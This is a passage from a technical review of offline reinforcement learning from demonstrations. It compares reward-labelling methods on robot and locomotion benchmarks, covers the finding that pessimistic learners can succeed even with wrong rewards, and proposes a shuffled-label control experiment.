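In the online tests, the agent had two demonstrations and no archive, and it practiced for a million steps from camera images. The table shows the sum of the success rates on nine Meta-World tasks, so the maximum is 900. The smoothed version of Seg-Match averages each reward with those just before and after it.

| Reward | Total success rate |
|---|---|
| TemporalOT | 449.6 |
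| Seg-Match, smoothed | 439.5 |
| Seg-Match | 413.4 |
| Transport | 391.9 |
| True reward (sparse) | 187.6 |
| Nearest distance | 0 |

Nearest distance, which had done well offline, never succeeded at any task. Dong and colleagues explain that it can give high rewards to states that are close to the expert's but from the wrong stage of the task, such as the starting position. The same problem hurt PWIL's nearest-example variant.

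They conclude that temporal order is essential online. The scores support a weaker conclusion, because transport ignores order, as nearest distance does, and still reaches 87 per cent of TemporalOT's total. Unlike nearest distance, transport has to match every part of the demonstration. Also, 44 of the 58 points between transport and TemporalOT come from two tasks on which transport's success rate had a standard deviation of about 36 points.

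The gap was much larger in the original TemporalOT paper, where TemporalOT averaged 61.1 per cent success and transport at the same discount averaged 35.5 per cent. Here the averages are 50.0 and 43.5 per cent. Dong and colleagues had to record new demonstrations for seven of the nine tasks, and they note that the expert policies sometimes performed poorly. This could explain why TemporalOT did worse than before, but not why transport did better.

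All the labelling rules except nearest distance beat the true reward by a wide margin, but this sparse reward is a weak baseline, since it led to no successes on four tasks. Two tasks account for 171.8 of its 187.6 points, and it beat every labelling rule on both, scoring 85.6 against at most 22.8 on one and 86.2 against at most 67.1 on the other. Meta-World also has hand-written rewards that give credit for partial progress, and comparing the labels with these would be a harder test.

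### When the nearest state is enough

Dong and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why nearest distance can keep up with transport offline. Let $g(s,a)$ be how much more the nearest-distance label pays for a step than the transport label does on average, and let $\rho(s,a)$ be the share of that step's labels on which the two rules disagree. Rearranged slightly, the bound is

$$J(\pi_{\text{ot}})-J(\pi_{\min})\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi_{\min}}[\rho g]-\mathbb E_{\text{archive}}[\rho g]-\alpha D(\pi_{\min},\pi_\beta)\Big)+\text{sampling error}.$$

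$\pi_{\text{ot}}$ and $\pi_{\min}$ are the policies learned from transport and nearest-distance labels, and $\pi_\beta$ is the archive's behaviour. $D$ measures how much the learned policy differs from that behaviour, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for the difference.

Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and the two rules disagree on every label. If the nearest-distance labels exceed the transport labels by 0.05 on an average archive step and by 0.06 on the learned policy's steps, the first two terms give $(0.06-0.05)/0.01=1$, out of a possible return of 100. The policy from nearest-distance labels is then almost as good as the one from transport labels. If the policy instead learns to wait at the starting position, where the nearest-distance labels might be too high by 0.9, the same terms give 85 and the bound guarantees very little. The penalty for straying from the archive makes that second case less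 likely offline.

In this theorem, $J$ is the average transport reward, so the bound compares how well two policies match the demonstration. It doesn't compare either set of labels with the true rewards. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a deterministic world. The bound depends on the learned policy, so nobody can evaluate it before training. Dong and colleagues use the theorem mainly to interpret their results.

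### One demonstration or twenty

As expected, more demonstrations helped in the tests by Lyu and colleagues. The table gives total locomotion scores with one demonstration and with ten.

| Method | One demonstration | Ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SEABO | 713.3 | 716.1 |
| OTR | 685.6 | 694.2 |
| PWIL | 626.1 | 638.0 |
| ORIL | 588.5 | 618.3 |
| UDS | 495.1 | 575.8 |

SEABO's gain of 2.8 points is too small to support a conclusion. UDS and ORIL gain the most, presumably because UDS uses real rewards only from the demonstrations and ORIL's classifier has more examples to learn from.

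However, when Dong and colleagues tested 1, 5, 10 and 20 demonstrations with IQL, nearest distance and transport performed worse with more demonstrations, while Seg-Match and TemporalOT maintained their performance. The researchers' explanation is that demonstrations differ in timing, so a state can be close to the wrong stage of one of them, and this happens more often as the number of demonstrations grows.

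SEABO puts all expert transitions into one search tree and takes the nearest from any demonstration, whereas Dong and colleagues compare each archive run with one demonstration at a time and keep the best labels, as OTR does. Suppose the first half of a run follows demonstration A exactly and is 4 units from B, and the second half follows B and is 4 units from A. The average distance is 0 with a single tree and 2 with separate comparisons, whichever demonstration is chosen. The single tree rewards switching between demonstrations, which is useful if A and B are crossing routes to the shelf, but harmful if the switch takes the robot back to an earlier stage.

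This difference may explain why SEABO and nearest distance behave differently, but it can't explain the conflicting results for optimal transport. OTR uses separate comparisons in both studies, yet it improved in one and declined in the other. The cause may be the datasets, since Lyu and colleagues tested only locomotion, while Dong and colleagues' main result combines locomotion, AntMaze and Adroit.

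Selection by true return also becomes less selective as the number of demonstrations grows, because each added demonstration is worse than those before it. Twenty runs are still a tiny fraction of the medium data for Hopper, but each Adroit task has only 25 human recordings. If twenty of those were demonstrations, most of the human dataset would match itself perfectly and get the highest reward under any of the four rules, so the labels would barely distinguish good runs from bad ones.

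Labelling also takes longer with more demonstrations. On one of the large AntMaze datasets, labelling with twenty demonstrations took 48 minutes for transport and 58 minutes for TemporalOT, while training IQL took 20 minutes.

### Training on the wrong rewards

Replacing a reward with a useless one is one way to measure what it contributes. Li and colleagues did this in about 16,000 training runs. They set every reward to zero, drew each reward at random between 0 and 1, or reversed the sign of the true rewards so that good behaviour received the lowest rewards.

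The tests used five learners. IQL and CQL are popular in practice, ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, and the decision transformer predicts actions from recent history and a target return. The table shows each learner's total score on the nine locomotion datasets used above. Plain cloning totals 470.0 in these tests.

| Learner | True rewards | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
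| PSPI | 772.0 | 567.0 | 576.7 | 545.4 |
| ATAC | 759.0 | 629.9 | 617.6 | 540.4 |
| CQL | 698.9 | 268.5 | 252.5 | 343.6 |
| IQL | 663.2 | 438.8 | 416.1 | 375.9 |
| Decision transformer | 638.1 | 613.3 | 626.8 | 620.9 |

ATAC scores 629.9 with no reward information, which is higher than the 588.5 that IQL reached with ORIL's trained classifier. If a paper paired a new labelling rule with ATAC and reported a total of 650, the rule would have added only about 20 points.

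The size of the effect varies greatly between datasets. On the medium dataset for Hopper, ATAC scored 84.8 with the true rewards, 94.0 with zero rewards, 92.3 with random rewards and 91.5 with reversed rewards. The agents trained on zero rewards nearly always stayed upright for the full 1,000 steps, while those trained on the true rewards lasted 808 steps on average. IQL also did better on this dataset with reversed rewards (63.0) than with true ones (57.4).

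SEABO and OTR each beat the true rewards by more than 12 points on this dataset. SEABO's labels probably helped, since its score of 80.9 is well above the 63.0 that IQL gets with reversed rewards. But reversed rewards can also beat the true rewards here, so doing so is not much of an achievement.

On the medium-expert data for HalfCheetah, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true rewards but only 41.0 to 46.4 with wrong ones, well below the 67.9 that cloning scored. The medium-replay data for Hopper were an intermediate case, where ATAC scored 101.5 with the true rewards and 48.1 to 77.2 with wrong ones.

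### Why staying within the data can be enough

Li and colleagues explain these results with a small grid world. An agent earns +1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava. A recording stops if the agent touches lava and otherwise continues to the time limit. The agent can stay at the key forever.

Suppose an episode has 20 steps and a pessimistic learner counts each missing step as −2. A run that touches lava at step 5 has 15 missing steps. With all rewards set to zero, its value is −30. A run that reaches the key has no missing steps, so its value is 0. With reversed rewards, touching lava earns +1 and touching the key earns −1, so the values become −29 and −1. The learner heads for the key in both cases. Cloning fails in this world because it also copies the actions that led to lava or to aimless wandering.

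Li and colleagues call this tendency a *survival instinct*. Their theory shows that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb 1[\mu(s_t,a_t)=0]\Big]\le0,$$

where $\tilde r$ is the wrong reward and $\mu(s,a)$ is how often a state-action pair occurs in the data. The constraint forbids the policy from ever doing anything the data don't contain. If every policy that satisfies it also performs well at the real task, the reward hardly matters. The guarantee requires data that cover what the best policy would do.

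Data can have this favourable bias for several reasons. If an optimal expert produced all of it, a learner can stay within the data only by acting like the expert. On the expert datasets for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, all five learners reached roughly the expert's level with wrong rewards. The bias can also arise when runs end because something goes wrong, as they do when Hopper falls, since long runs then tend to be good ones. In the medium data for Hopper, the score is almost proportional to a run's length.

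All HalfCheetah runs last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate their quality. This fits the ReBRAC results, where most of the gap between labels and true rewards came from HalfCheetah. The medium-replay data also weaken the bias, because they come from many different policies and include many ways to keep going, not all of them good. More varied data can therefore make a learner depend more on its reward.

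Robot tasks can have the same bias. For each of 15 Meta-World tasks, Li and colleagues collected ten clean runs of a scripted policy and 100 noisy ones. They ended successful runs at the goal, which they marked as a permanent state, and let failed runs continue for 500 steps. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82 per cent of the time with the true rewards and between 83 and 92 per cent with the wrong ones, compared with 58 per cent for cloning. IQL was less robust, succeeding 60 per cent of the time with the true rewards, 61 with zeros, 34 with random rewards and 11 with reversed ones. The favourable bias depends on how the recordings end, and Li and colleagues note that Meta-World data without the end markers generally wouldn't have it.

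### A control for labelling methods

Li and colleagues recommend that anyone testing an offline learner also train it on wrong rewards. They turn the results into a measure of the dataset's bias,

$$\text{bias}=\frac{J^*}{\max\{J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{reversed}}),\,0\}},$$

where $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return and the other terms are the true returns of the policies trained on each wrong reward. With the normalised score in place of the return and $J^*=100$, ATAC's scores give about 12 for the medium data for Hopper and 1.7 for the medium-expert data for HalfCheetah. The measure is infinite if all three wrong rewards lead to the best possible return.

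Their figures for IQL don't transfer directly to SEABO or OTR. For Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues removed the steps on which the body falls before training on wrong rewards, so that falling would count as leaving the data. Even with the true rewards, removing those steps lowers IQL's total on the six Hopper and Walker2d datasets from 474.7 to 195.0, below the 306.9 it scores with zero rewards. They also tuned the settings of every learner except the decision transformer separately for each kind of reward, using true scores that a laboratory wouldn't have.

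HalfCheetah doesn't have the first problem because its runs never end early. Over its three datasets, IQL scores a total of 188.5 with true rewards and 131.9 with all rewards set to zero, while cloning scores 146.0. With SEABO's labels, the total was 176.4 in tests by Lyu and colleagues. The two studies used different settings, but the comparison suggests that the labels contributed about 30 to 45 points and that the data and learner contributed the rest.

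Two earlier experiments come close to a wrong-reward control. One is UDS, which totals 495.1 with IQL, roughly what IQL gets without informative labels. By that measure, about 220 of SEABO's 713 points come from its labels. The other is the ORIL paper's test of constant labels, in which the learner lost most of its return on the sliding task but only about a fifth on the stacking task. Most of the stacking result therefore didn't depend on the trained reward.

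A closer control for a rule such as SEABO would shuffle its labels at random among the archive steps and leave the learner's settings and the ends of the runs unchanged. The rewards would keep their range, average and sign but would no longer depend on closeness to the demonstration. This control matters for Hopper and Walker2d, where any positive reward favours staying upright for longer. The difference in performance between the original and shuffled labels would measure what closeness adds.

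The laboratory can run this test on its own archive if somebody counts the mugs that end up on the shelf. The result may depend on when the operators stopped each recording. If they stopped whenever the arm dropped the mug, a pessimistic learner can learn to avoid drops even with shuffled labels. The learner depends much more on the reward to distinguish a dropped mug from one on the shelf if every attempt ran for the same length of time.
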